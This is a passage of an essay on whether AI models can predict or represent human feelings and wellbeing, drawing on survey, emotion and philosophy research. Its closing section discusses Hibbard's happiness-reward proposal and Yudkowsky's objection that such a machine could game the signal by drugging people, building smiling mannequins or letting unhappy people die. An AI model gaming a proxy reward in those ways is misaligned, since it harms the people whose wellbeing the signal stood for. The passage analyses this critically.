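In *Persona-E²*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied how people differ in their emotional reactions to the same events. They had 36 young adults read descriptions of 3,111 events and say how each one made them feel, choosing from Ekman's six emotions and "neutral". The researchers also sorted the readers into six groups by personality, using questionnaires the readers had completed. Readers in the same group agreed 49 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on the group, while readers from different groups agreed 35 to 43 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because each group had only 3 to 11 members, but they suggest that some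 of the apparent noise in emotion labels comes from stable differences between people.

The researchers then picked out events to which readers had clear reactions that depended on their personality, and asked language models to predict those reactions. GPT-5.1 was right 29 per cent of the time without a personality profile, 27 per cent with one, and 31 per cent with both the profile and instructions to reason step by step. Random guessing among the seven options would be right about 14 per cent of the time. When its second guess also counted, the model was right 49 per cent of the time without the profile and 56 per cent with it. The profile hardly helped the model choose the right reaction first, though it may have helped it narrow down the possibilities.

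But a personality profile gives little detail about a person's life. It might show that the widow is conscientious, but not that she got up at three every morning for four years. A model given her full history could probably infer that she was likely to feel relief. Even then, it would be predicting the typical reaction of someone with her history, and another woman with the same history might feel no relief.

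*Fluent but Unfeeling* illustrates how a language model can choose an emotion that is more typical of a situation than the one the writer felt. The researchers took posts in which people named their own emotion, hid the word, and asked language models to fill the gap. One post, about a video game that divided its fans, reads "I feel ___ to admit that i like the last of us part 2!" When the models' words differed from the writers', the researchers noted 57 times that the model's word fitted a published definition of the emotion better, and 25 times that the writer's did.

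Information about the particular person can help more than a better theory. *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict people's own ratings of valence and arousal from what they had written. A language model predicted these ratings well, especially when it also received earlier information about the same writer. But people's recent ratings were the most useful guide to how their feelings would change next, and the text added little. If the same holds for the widow, her ratings from last week would predict tomorrow's mood better than an essay about her day.

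### Predicting life satisfaction from the facts of a life

Models trained on survey data predict life satisfaction from many circumstances rather than a single event. The standard variables that Oparina and colleagues used covered age, sex, ethnicity, religion, household, marital status, income, health, disability, weight, work, home ownership, region and month of interview. These accounted for at most 14 per cent of the differences in life satisfaction. Using nearly all the variables in the surveys raised this to about 30 per cent.

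For a single person, even the larger figure is not very informative. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the better model will typically miss by 1.7. If it predicts a 6 for the widow and its errors follow a bell curve, about a third of people with her recorded circumstances would answer below 4.3 or above 7.7.

The researchers also measured how much their models relied on each variable. They shuffled one variable at a time among the people in the test data, so that a widow might be given a stranger's marital status, and recorded how far the R-squared fell. The most important variables concerned health, relationships, money and personality, much as earlier research had found. Money mattered more in the United States than in the other two countries, largely because the surveys had different questions. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers used similar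 variables for all three countries.

Gradient boosting can also find patterns that nobody specified in advance. Predicted satisfaction stopped rising once annual household income, adjusted for household size, passed about £40,000 in the British data and about €50,000 in the German data. The American data showed no such limit, but that survey recorded income only in bands, and the top band included everyone above $100,000. In all three countries, predicted satisfaction was lowest in middle age and rose again towards retirement.

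None of these patterns shows what would happen if someone's circumstances changed. People with fulfilling relationships are more satisfied, but satisfied people may also find it easier to keep their friends. The model would predict a higher score for the widow if someone changed "widowed" to "married" on her form, but that isn't a good reason to advise her to remarry. Oparina and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and suggest studying causes next.

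In *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the study, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) said they were asking which methods best predict people's answers to wellbeing questions, and made no claim about how those answers relate to underlying feelings.

### Asking a language model

Training such a model requires a survey, and many countries can't afford good ones. If a language model had already learned enough about human lives, it could estimate people's satisfaction without training on survey answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* tested this idea on 64,000 people in 64 countries.

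The best two language models, GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3, missed people's answers by 1.57 points on average, and the worst, Gemma 3, missed by 1.80. Linear regression missed by 1.37, but it had the advantage of learning from 80 per cent of the survey, while the language models had received no training for the task. A fairer comparison is with guessing the average for everyone, which would miss by roughly 1.7 or 1.8 points. This estimate uses the standard deviation among people with similar incomes in the same wave of the survey, about 2.2 points, and assumes a bell curve, for which the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations. By this estimate, the best language models did somewhat better than guessing the average and the worst did no better, though nobody could know the average without running a survey.

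All the models, including the regression, made their largest errors on people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Part of this is unavoidable. If nine of ten people with identical circumstances answer 7 and one answers 2, the guess with the smallest average error is 7, which is 5 points off for the person who most needs help. But the pattern was stronger for the language models, so this doesn't fully explain their errors.

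The language models underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. After the researchers adjusted for income, health and other circumstances, the countries' real averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US average, and LLaMA's within 0.2. The estimates did not reflect that Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians are considerably more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest. They were also only slightly below average for Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans, whose real adjusted scores were the lowest of all. These errors are harder to excuse because each description included the person's country, so a model with accurate information about satisfaction in each place could have got these averages right.

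The models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people feel they have, and too much to unemployment, poor health and the importance of democracy. All except Claude 3.5 Haiku gave too much weight to education. People write a great deal about education as a route to a good life, and the researchers suspect that the models learned from this writing rather than from how satisfied educated people are. Errors were larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which supply less of the text that models learn from.

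When the researchers told Claude that average satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is lower than in most other regions, its errors for that region fell substantially. But its predictions for Latin America, which the researchers hadn't mentioned, also changed, so correcting a language model with one fact is riskier than correcting a number in a table.

### Unicorns and dinosaurs

To find out how the models reach such estimates, the same researchers ran an experiment with invented facts. In one version, they gave a model fabricated research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives, and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The model couldn't have learned either link in training.

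They then added one of seven statements to descriptions of real survey respondents. The first and last statements came from the papers. The five between them, which the papers had not mentioned, shifted gradually in meaning from one to the other, from hearing messages from mythical beings to keeping an ancient dragon as a pet. If the model had learned only what the papers reported, its predictions should have changed at the two ends and stayed flat between them.

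The predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA shifted gradually along the path instead. When the researchers swapped the claims, so that the papers said dinosaurs made people more satisfied, the slope reversed. Papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too weakly for the researchers to be sure the papers had any effect.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on similar wording rather than on understanding. The experiment is good evidence that the models generalise by similarity, but not that doing so is a mistake. Someone who believed a report that dinosaur companions make people miserable might reasonably worry about a pet dragon too. To show that the models lacked understanding, the researchers would have needed statements that are worded similarly but should affect people differently.

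Many descriptions of real life use similar words but imply different feelings. "She slept alone for the first time in four years" and "she slept through the night for the first time in four years" share most of their words, but the first suggests loneliness and the second relief. A model that relied only on the wording would give them similar scores. Current language models can probably tell these two sentences apart, but they may not be able to do so for every life a survey might describe.

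### Repeating the test on newer models

The four models in that study were small even when it came out in 2025, and are now several generations old. One of its researchers has since tested newer ones in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026), which gave six models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The newer models all correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied, but slightly exaggerated the difference. For each step up a ten-step income ladder, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher in people's own answers and 0.24 to 0.28 points higher in the models' predictions.

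But the predictions varied much less than the answers. The table shows the standard deviation among people on the same income step, averaged over the ten steps. The last column applies a rule about best guesses, explained below.

| Source | Standard deviation | Share of people's own | R-squared that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 2.17 | 100% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 40% | 0.16 |
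| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 41% | 0.17 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 44% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 45% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 47% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 76% | 0.57 |

Powdthavee treats the lack of variety as a distortion, and for some purposes it is one. A government that used such predictions to count how many people rate their lives at 3 or below could get far too low a number. As guesses about individuals, however, the predictions ought to vary less than the answers. The best guess for a person is the average answer of everyone with the same profile, and averages vary less than the people who make them up. For a model that always makes the best guess,

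standard deviation of predictions = √R² × standard deviation of answers

If circumstances can account for about a fifth of the variance between people, the best predictions will have a standard deviation about 45 per cent as large as that of people's answers. Five of the six models are close to that. Gemini's predictions vary more, which makes them look the most lifelike, but that much variation would be optimal only if its R-squared were about 0.57, close to the noise ceiling for any model. Much of the extra variation is therefore probably error. The older models also understated the differences between countries, which the same reasoning doesn't justify because those were already differences between averages.

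Powdthavee also found that the models were fairly good at identifying which groups' answers vary most. Poorer people's answers are more spread out than richer people's. In people's answers, the standard deviation on the lowest income step was about 45 per cent higher than overall, and in Claude's predictions it was about 58 per cent higher than overall. The other models showed a similar pattern, though none matched people's answers exactly.

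A further experiment tested whether Claude was just applying a rule that poor people's satisfaction varies more. Powdthavee gave each of 2,000 profiles all ten income steps in turn and changed nothing else. Raising the income raised the predicted satisfaction but hardly affected how much the predictions varied. When he instead removed income from the profiles, the predictions for poorer people still varied more. Claude must have been picking up the pattern from the rest of the profile, such as people's jobs, education and material hardship. This is a more impressive use of circumstances than the unicorn experiment would suggest, but it is still knowledge about groups. A model can infer from the widow's profile that people like her give very different answers, but not which answer she gave.

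### When the inputs are already feelings

Some studies report much better results than these. *A study on the factors influencing university students' subjective well-being* (Zhang, Amran and colleagues, 2026) sorted 384 Chinese students into low, moderate and high wellbeing, and its best algorithm was right 81.8 per cent of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with a test group of 77 students, where the best algorithm classified 63 correctly and plain logistic regression classified 62. Most students reported fairly high wellbeing, so always guessing the most common level might also have scored well.

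The main reason for caution is that the algorithm predicted students' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire from their answers to similar questions. Its inputs included their answers to a 90-question checklist of psychological symptoms, and the most important input was depression. The wellbeing questionnaire has sections on psychological health, relationships and family atmosphere. Because of this overlap, the algorithm could predict wellbeing scores accurately without identifying what causes wellbeing.

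Adding a depression questionnaire to a model's inputs can raise its R-squared without improving how it models the effect of circumstances on people. Suppose life satisfaction answers have a variance of 4, of which circumstances account for 1.0, a person's general mood and outlook for 1.4, and error for the remaining 1.6. A model that uses only circumstances can reach an R-squared of 1.0 / 4 = 0.25. If it also uses a depression questionnaire that captures mood and outlook perfectly, it can reach (1.0 + 1.4) / 4 = 0.60. It might exceed 0.60 if people filled in both questionnaires at one sitting, because a passing bad mood would make both sets of answers more negative and the model could then predict part of the error.

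*Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) used language models to estimate people's scores on a wellbeing questionnaire from transcripts of them talking. On the most informative transcripts, the estimates ranked people in a similar order to the questionnaire, with a correlation of up to 0.8. This may be partly because people sometimes directly mention things the questionnaire covers, such as having nobody to talk to.

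These methods can still be useful. A counsellor who wants to know which students are struggling should ask about depression, and a model that estimates wellbeing from an ordinary conversation might spare people a long form. But a high score is not evidence that the model can predict someone's feelings from their circumstances.

Models that use reports of distress can also score poorly. *Psychological distress, digital behavioral risks, and physical activity* predicted the happiness and life satisfaction of 1,479 Tunisian adults from distress, compulsive internet use, fear of being without a phone, and exercise, but its best R-squared was only about 0.15. Distress alone had a correlation of −0.40 with happiness, which gives an R-squared of 0.16, so the other inputs added almost nothing.

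Oparina and colleagues left out questions about happiness, mental health and satisfaction with particular parts of life, so their 0.3 is a much better guide to what circumstances can predict. But two of the three strongest predictors in their British data were whether people worry a lot and whether they are relaxed. These are classed as personality traits in the survey, but they also describe how people usually feel. So even 0.3 probably overstates how well a model could predict life satisfaction from circumstances alone.

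## Whether a model can represent what a feeling is like

Better data could raise all these scores. But even if a model were never wrong about the widow's answers to questions, her pulse, her brain activity or what she will tell her sister next week, some philosophers would still doubt that it represents her grief, because it might leave out what the grief is like for her.

### The bat and the colour scientist

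In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats find their way by shrieking and listening for echoes, and no human sense works quite like that. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Only a creature with a similar enough point of view can grasp what it is like.
3. Scientists try to describe things in ways that anyone could understand, whatever their point of view.
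4. So even a complete scientific description of a bat would leave out what it is like to be one.

The same argument applies to grief. There is something it is like to grieve for a husband, and only someone with a similar enough point of view can understand it. The model describes the widow in numbers that an intelligent alien with no attachment to anyone could understand equally well, so the numbers leave out what her grief is like.

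Nagel concluded that nobody yet understood how a physical account could include experience, not that experience isn't physical. His argument is weaker when applied to two people than to a person and a bat. A reader who has lost a parent can use the widow's description to imagine much of what she feels. A language model has been trained on far more such descriptions than any person has read, but it may have no experience from which to imagine her grief.

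In the 1980s, Frank Jackson made an argument about a scientist called Mary. As Popular Science's *Color doesn't exist* retells it, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything science can teach about colour. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colour.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a new fact, which is what it is like to see red.
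3. So not every fact about seeing colour is a physical fact.

Suppose a researcher has never felt joy because of a lifelong illness. She builds a perfect model of joy and understands every number in it. Then a new treatment works, and she wakes up joyful. If she learns a new fact about joy that morning, her model did not contain that fact.

The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Popular Science that Mary's case counts against materialism, the view that physics can explain everything, including experience. Jackson later decided that the argument fails. Philosophers who also reject it disagree about where it goes wrong, and their answers have different consequences for what a model could represent.

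### Three replies

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities rather than facts. She can now imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who has learned to ride a bicycle can do something no book could have taught them. On this view, the researcher's model was missing no facts about joy, and that morning she gained the ability to call joy to mind.

However, people can know what an experience is like without having these abilities. The widow may know exactly how her guilt feels at eight in the morning but be unable to recall or imagine that particular feeling a year later. Her knowledge at eight therefore seems to be more than an ability.

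Other philosophers, such as Brian Loar, argue that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. Someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing that it contains H₂O, although these are the same fact. Similarly, the widow's grief may be a state of her brain that a scanner can record from outside, while she knows it by being in that state. If so, a model could represent every fact about her grief, though not in the way she knows it.

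This is probably the best reply, because it explains the researcher's surprise without adding anything mysterious to the world. But it leaves open why being in a certain brain state should feel like grief. Nobody has explained this, whereas chemists can explain why a liquid made of H₂O is wet.

Functionalists define a mental state by what usually causes it and what it causes. Grief, for example, would be the state that bereavement tends to produce and that disturbs sleep, draws a person's thoughts back to the dead and makes parties hard to bear. If they are right, a full account of those causes and effects leaves out nothing about grief. But a model can describe everything grief does without containing a state that does those things, so it need not be grieving itself.

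Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply theories of this general kind to language agents, programs that use a language model to make plans and store their goals and memories as sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. According to theories that define desire by how a being is disposed to act, the agent wanted the party to happen. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents could have wellbeing even if they are not conscious. However, if the party were cancelled and the agent felt nothing, many people would deny that anything bad had happened to it and would take this as a reason to reject the theory.

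None of this makes a model's estimates wrong. A hospital can add up minutes of pain without a computer that can represent what pain is like. Jackson even assumes that all of Mary's predictions about people's colour vision are right.

### Swapped feelings

A different argument does put the estimates in doubt. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, and grass looks to the first person the way tomatoes look to the second. Both have learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so they never discover the difference.

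If their reports and behaviour match completely, no amount of such data could reveal the swap. Bayes' rule gives:

odds of a swap, given the data = odds of a swap beforehand × P(data, given a swap) / P(data, given no swap)

The data are equally likely either way, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The odds of a swap can still be low beforehand, because people have similar eyes and brains and it would be strange to believe in a swap with no cause. Brain scans add some support. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes a study of 15 people in which researchers could tell from brain activity which colour someone was looking at, and the responses varied little from person to person. But Andreas Bartels, one of the researchers, said that such findings can't show how it feels to see red.

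How much a swap matters for wellbeing depends on which part of a feeling it changes. Suppose the widow's sadness feels heavy, her sister's feels like what the widow would call cold, and both are equally unpleasant. Even a hedonist would say the women are doing equally badly. A swap of valence would be much worse. If the sister felt at parties what the widow feels at funerals, but still smiled and kept going to parties, every survey and sensor would record her misery as enjoyment.

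It is doubtful that this second swap is possible. Someone can see red without wanting anything in particular to happen, but a pain seems to be awful partly because the person wants it to stop. If so, someone whose pleasures and pains were swapped would start avoiding parties and seeking out funerals, and other people would notice.

Feeling and behaviour are less closely linked than this suggests. In Parfit's example, an addict takes a drug that gives no pleasure, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that a person could act out of duty without any pleasure. A model therefore can't infer pleasure directly from choices. But it is much easier to believe that someone could make a few choices without pleasure than that they could seek out misery all their life without complaint or any sign of strain.

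A difference in strength is harder to rule out than a difference in valence. All of one person's feelings could be stronger than another's without changing anything either of them says or does, as with Ann and Ben, the patients who both needed the only dose of painkiller. Wellbeing researchers have most reason to worry about this form of the swap argument.

### Matching two maps without labels

Some researchers have found a way to test for swaps that earlier methods would have missed. They map each person's experiences by how similar they are to one another, then compare the maps. The usual method is to assume that one person's red corresponds to the other's and check whether the distances agree, but this assumes much of what the researchers want to find out. A stricter test is to remove the labels and see whether the two maps can be matched using the distances alone.

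Suppose the widow says that grief and loneliness are 1 apart, loneliness and boredom 3 apart, and grief and boredom 4 apart. Her sister rates three feelings that the researchers know only as X, Y and Z. She puts X and Y 3 apart, Y and Z 1 apart, and X and Z 4 apart. Y must be loneliness, because it is 1 away from one feeling and 3 away from the other. So Z must be grief and X must be boredom. If loneliness had been equally far from grief and boredom, the researchers could not have told from the distances which of X and Z was grief.

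Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, did this with 93 colours. They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, most of them probably to red and green. Participants saw pairs of colours and rated how different they looked. There were 4,371 possible pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162. The researchers therefore combined the answers of 128 people at a time to make one map. A computer then looked for the matching that made the following sum as small as possible:

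Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

Here D_ij is the distance between colours i and j on one map, D′_kl is the distance between colours k and l on the other, and Γ_ik is how strongly the computer matches i with k. The sum grows when the computer matches two similar colours on one map with two very different colours on the other. The researchers put the labels back only after the matching, then counted how many colours the computer had matched correctly. The table gives averages over 20 random pairs of groups.

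| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision and typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind and colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical vision and colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary comparison would not have revealed the failure in the third row. In one pair of groups, the distances on the typical map and the colour-blind map had a correlation of 0.66, which looks like fairly good agreement. But colour-blind people put reds and greens close together, which was probably enough to prevent a match.

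The method can detect some swaps. If only red and green were swapped in the sister's experience, she would find turquoise more similar to tomatoes than to grass, and the computer would match her red with other people's green. The method can't detect a swap that changes every colour but keeps all the distances the same. Allen makes this point against news coverage that called the study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experience of colour. He also says the researchers hypothesise that people whose experiences have the same structure have identical experiences. But Kawakita and colleagues describe a match as necessary for two people to have the same experiences, not as sufficient, so his objection applies more to the news coverage than to the study.

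The results are also limited to groups, and the researchers estimate that a reliable map of one person would take more than 4,000 judgements. People may also rate colours partly by what they have learned about them, such as that pink is a pale red, instead of by how they look. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) suggests that the approach could be even more useful for tastes and smells, because people find the structure of these experiences hard to introspect and know much less about how they relate to one another. Both reasons also apply to many feelings.

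### Maps of emotions

*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to emotions. Its main data came from people who watched 550 short videos and rated their feelings on 80 emotion scales, with four people using each scale. The researchers split the ratings into two groups, made a map of the videos from each, and matched the maps without labels. They also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that accepts video, to estimate how people would feel, and matched a map made from its estimates with the human one.

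| Measure | Two human groups | Gemini and people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of ratings for one video | 0.31 | 0.37 | About 0 |
| Correlation of distances between videos | 0.86 | 0.56 | About 0 |
| Videos matched to themselves | 16.4% | 2.4% | About 1% |
| Videos matched within the right category | 66% | 51% | 17–19% |

People's ratings of a single video differed a lot, but the two human maps were similar enough for the computer to match one in six of the 550 videos exactly. Gemini's ratings of single videos were as close to people's ratings as those were to each other, but its map matched the human maps only in broad categories, such as frightening or cute videos. Newer models may do better.

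Gemini's mistakes often came from failing to identify what mattered in an event. In one video from a second set, a person on a sledge narrowly missed a car. Viewers mostly felt relief, but Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. The widow's relief depends even more on what might have happened, because it comes from a night when nobody needed her.

A model could match the distances between feelings perfectly and still leave out much of what matters to wellbeing. Suppose grief, relief and joy have valences of −3, 1 and 2. Grief and relief are then 4 apart, relief and joy 1, and grief and joy 5. If the valences were 3, −1 and −2, so that grief was pleasant and joy unpleasant, the distances would be the same. Distances alone don't show which end of the map is pleasant. They also lack a neutral point, as do the pleasantness scores that Mazeika and colleagues' model gave to videos.

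Asanuma and colleagues also left intensity out of their maps. They measured similarity by the proportions between ratings, so a video that scores 80 for fear and 40 for disgust counts as identical to one that scores 40 and 20. This is reasonable for studying how emotions relate to one another. But someone who felt everything half as strongly would have the same map, and a government that wanted to reduce suffering would need to tell the two people apart.

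### A colour map made from text

The structure of some language models' colour judgements closely matches that of people's, but this does not prove that the models see colours as people do. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same 93 colours that people had compared, written as web colour codes, and asked how similar they were. Without using labels, a computer matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours to the right human colours, compared with 11.8 per cent for GPT-3.5, an older model.

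GPT-4 was probably not just calculating distances from the codes, because two standard formulas for the distance between colours, used in its place, matched only 4 to 5 per cent of the colours. Its score is higher than the 51 per cent for two groups of people, but that doesn't mean it knows human colour vision better than humans do. The researchers compared GPT-4 with a map made from all 426 people with typical vision, which contains less noise than a map made from 128.

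In their later study, Kawakita and colleagues cite this result as an example of why a match is not sufficient, and say they don't claim language models are conscious. The result also strengthens the worry that people's similarity ratings partly reflect what they have learned, because GPT-4 got close to those ratings from text. GPT-4 therefore models human colour experience very well in the third sense of modelling, but nobody has shown that it has any colour experience of its own.

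### Whether understanding a feeling requires feelings

Nobody but the widow feels her grief, so a system that doesn't feel it may still be able to understand her. Verdicchio, in *The Boundaries of Affective Computing*, points out that people feel only their own emotions and have to infer everyone else's from words, tone, actions and appearance. He concludes that affective computing deals with expressions of emotion, not emotions themselves, and that even a person's own description of a feeling is not the feeling. The widow's sister faces the same limits, although she can draw on feelings of her own.

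Having had a feeling helps people to understand it in others, but it can also mislead them. A woman who was devastated when her husband died might assume that a newly widowed neighbour is devastated too, and not consider that she might be relieved. A counsellor who has never been bereaved but has listened to hundreds of carers might guess that she is relieved. Knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of experience in working out what someone feels.

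Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that this is not enough for medical care. They think that some kinds of intelligence can run on machines but emotional intelligence cannot, partly because emotions have biological roots and partly because a machine that simulates them does so only as a strategy. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) cites them among researchers who hold that patients must see their carer as genuinely motivated to help, because the carer feels that their wellbeing matters in itself. The argument can be put in four steps:

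1. In some kinds of care, patients need someone who is genuinely moved by what happens to them.
2. To be moved in this way, a carer must have emotions.
3. AI systems have no emotions and can only simulate them.
4. So AI systems can't provide those kinds of care.

The claim that patients need real concern is plausible in the case of a widow who felt relieved when her husband died and asks a counsellor whether she was a bad wife. If she believes the counsellor cares about her, she may find it easier to accept that her relief was not a betrayal. The same kind words might not help if she thinks nobody means them. The claim that AI systems have no emotions is harder to support, because it depends on whether emotions require biology, which a functionalist would deny.

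Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, focus instead on how AI expressions of empathy make people feel. They propose that simulated empathy could improve human welfare, partly because it lacks some of the biases in human empathy, but they also see serious pitfalls. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* argues that whether an AI system needs real feelings depends on how it is used. A system that assists with care may not need them, but patients in therapy or with a long illness may need to feel truly cared for.

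Some evidence suggests that people can feel cared for by a machine they don't believe has feelings. Picard describes a month-long exercise programme in which Tim Bickmore gave some users an animated character that talked about their feelings and sometimes expressed concern, and gave others a character that discussed only the task. The first group doubted that their character had feelings or really cared, and Picard thought they were right. Yet they gave it higher ratings for trust, respect and caring about them than the second group gave theirs, on both day 7 and day 27. But these users wanted help exercising more, and someone whose husband has died may need more than a friendly manner.

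In her 1997 book, Picard expressed "serious doubt" that machines would ever have feelings. She thought machines separate expression from feeling more easily than people do. Macintosh computers, for example, had for years displayed a smile when they started up, but few people thought the computer was happy. Her doubt does not undermine affective computing, which does not require a machine to share the feelings it recognises.

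### Emotion vectors inside a language model

A smile on a screen is only a picture. Language models are harder to judge, because something inside them corresponds to emotions and changes what they do. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

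vector for "sad" = average during the sad stories − average during all the stories

After removing patterns that also appear in neutral text, they used these vectors to measure how strongly the model represented each emotion as it read new text. The model represented "terrified" more strongly when a user wrote that they felt great after taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, than when the dose was 1,000 milligrams. The model was therefore responding to the meaning of the whole message and not only to its emotional words. These vectors also don't simply measure the user's feelings, because this user was not terrified.

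The vectors form a map much like the human one. The direction in which they vary most correlates with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next correlates with arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler programs that learn how words are used might produce a similar map.

Their more important finding is that the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. They then added the "blissful" vector to the model's internal numbers while it read about half of the activities, which raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one of these activities over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77 per cent of the time. The "hostile"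 vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce the original 50 per cent to about 15 per cent.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on how people act when they feel an emotion and driven by representations of that emotion. They stress that this doesn't imply any subjective experience. They found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in Claude. The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase, and could represent a user's emotion at one moment and a fictional character's at another.

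Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reply that even "functional emotions" is too strong. They don't require conscious feeling either, but they think an emotion must involve interpreting a situation flexibly and reorganising how a system processes everything else. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They see no such changes in Claude. They also object that Claude has one consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas in human brains the same emotion produces different patterns on different occasions. To them, this suggests that Claude has learned only the concept of fear.

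The objection about consistency is weak. Sofroniew and colleagues made each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, so they would have got a single pattern for fear however much the individual cases varied. The objection about reorganising is stronger. The model's structure is fixed, but the weight it gives to each earlier word depends on the text, so researchers could test whether the "afraid" vector makes it give more weight to words about threats, and for how long.

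Even a positive result would not show that Claude feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) separates three questions that are easy to confuse: what a state is like, what it does, and how it relates to other states. Changing a vector and watching the model's choices gives evidence of what the state does, and comparing vectors gives evidence of how states are related. Neither shows what a state is like, or whether it is like anything. A functionalist might reply that a state that did everything fear does would be fear, but Claude's vectors are far from doing all of that.

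Zare also argues that an emotion representation has nothing to be accurate about and can only be more or less appropriate to a situation. This may be true of the model's own emotions. But when Claude represents a user's grief, it can be wrong about what the user feels, and a model of human wellbeing needs this kind of representation.

### Which kinds of modelling are at risk

Each of these arguments threatens some of the four senses of modelling and leaves the others alone.

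| Argument | Predicting reports | Estimating the state behind them | Representing how feelings relate | Having the feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bat and Mary | Safe | At risk only if the estimate must convey what the state is like | Safe | Not ruled out, but knowing the facts is not enough |
| Swapped experiences | Safe | At risk, especially for how strong a feeling is | Safe if the swap keeps the distances | Behaviour can't confirm it |
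| Structure without feeling | Safe | Valence, intensity and the neutral point stay open | Safe | A matching map can't confirm it |
| Empathy requires feeling | Safe | Mostly safe, since knowledge can replace some experience | Safe | The argument assumes that machines lack it |

The bat and Mary are the most famous of these arguments, but they matter least to a hospital or a government. A hospital can test whether a new drug relieves pain without software that represents what pain is like. It does need to know how much worse one patient's pain is than another's, and this is uncertain even if every prediction is correct, because the same reported pain may be stronger in one patient than in another. Someone who wants a companion in grief may not care whether her sadness is estimated at a 6 or a 7, but she may care very much whether the companion can feel sorry for her.

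## What is lost when a signal stands in for wellbeing

A model that only predicts how people feel does not change their feelings. Once a system also acts to raise the number it predicts, that number can stop reflecting how people feel, even if the two were closely linked in the training data.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed such a system in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He expected machines to become far more intelligent than people, and he didn't trust written rules to keep them safe because he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted to give machines unconditional love for all humans instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more powerful machines as a source of reward, to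 reinforce whatever behaviour made people happy.

Hibbard warned that a machine told to maximise average happiness might let unhappy people die. If four people rate their happiness at 8, 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 8 if the fourth person dies. His model was therefore a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

### Smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that a machine could earn this reward without making anyone's life better, for example by drugging people into euphoria or building vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. In a mailing-list email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) replied that only a crude machine reacting to immediate rewards would do this. He said an intelligent machine would learn that happiness comes from things like family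 life, friends, freedom and a meaningful vocation, and would promote those. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard's example undermines his own argument. He would reject the tape recording because he cares about his wife as well as the sound. Someone who cared only about the sound might prefer the recording, since it would sound equally good every day.

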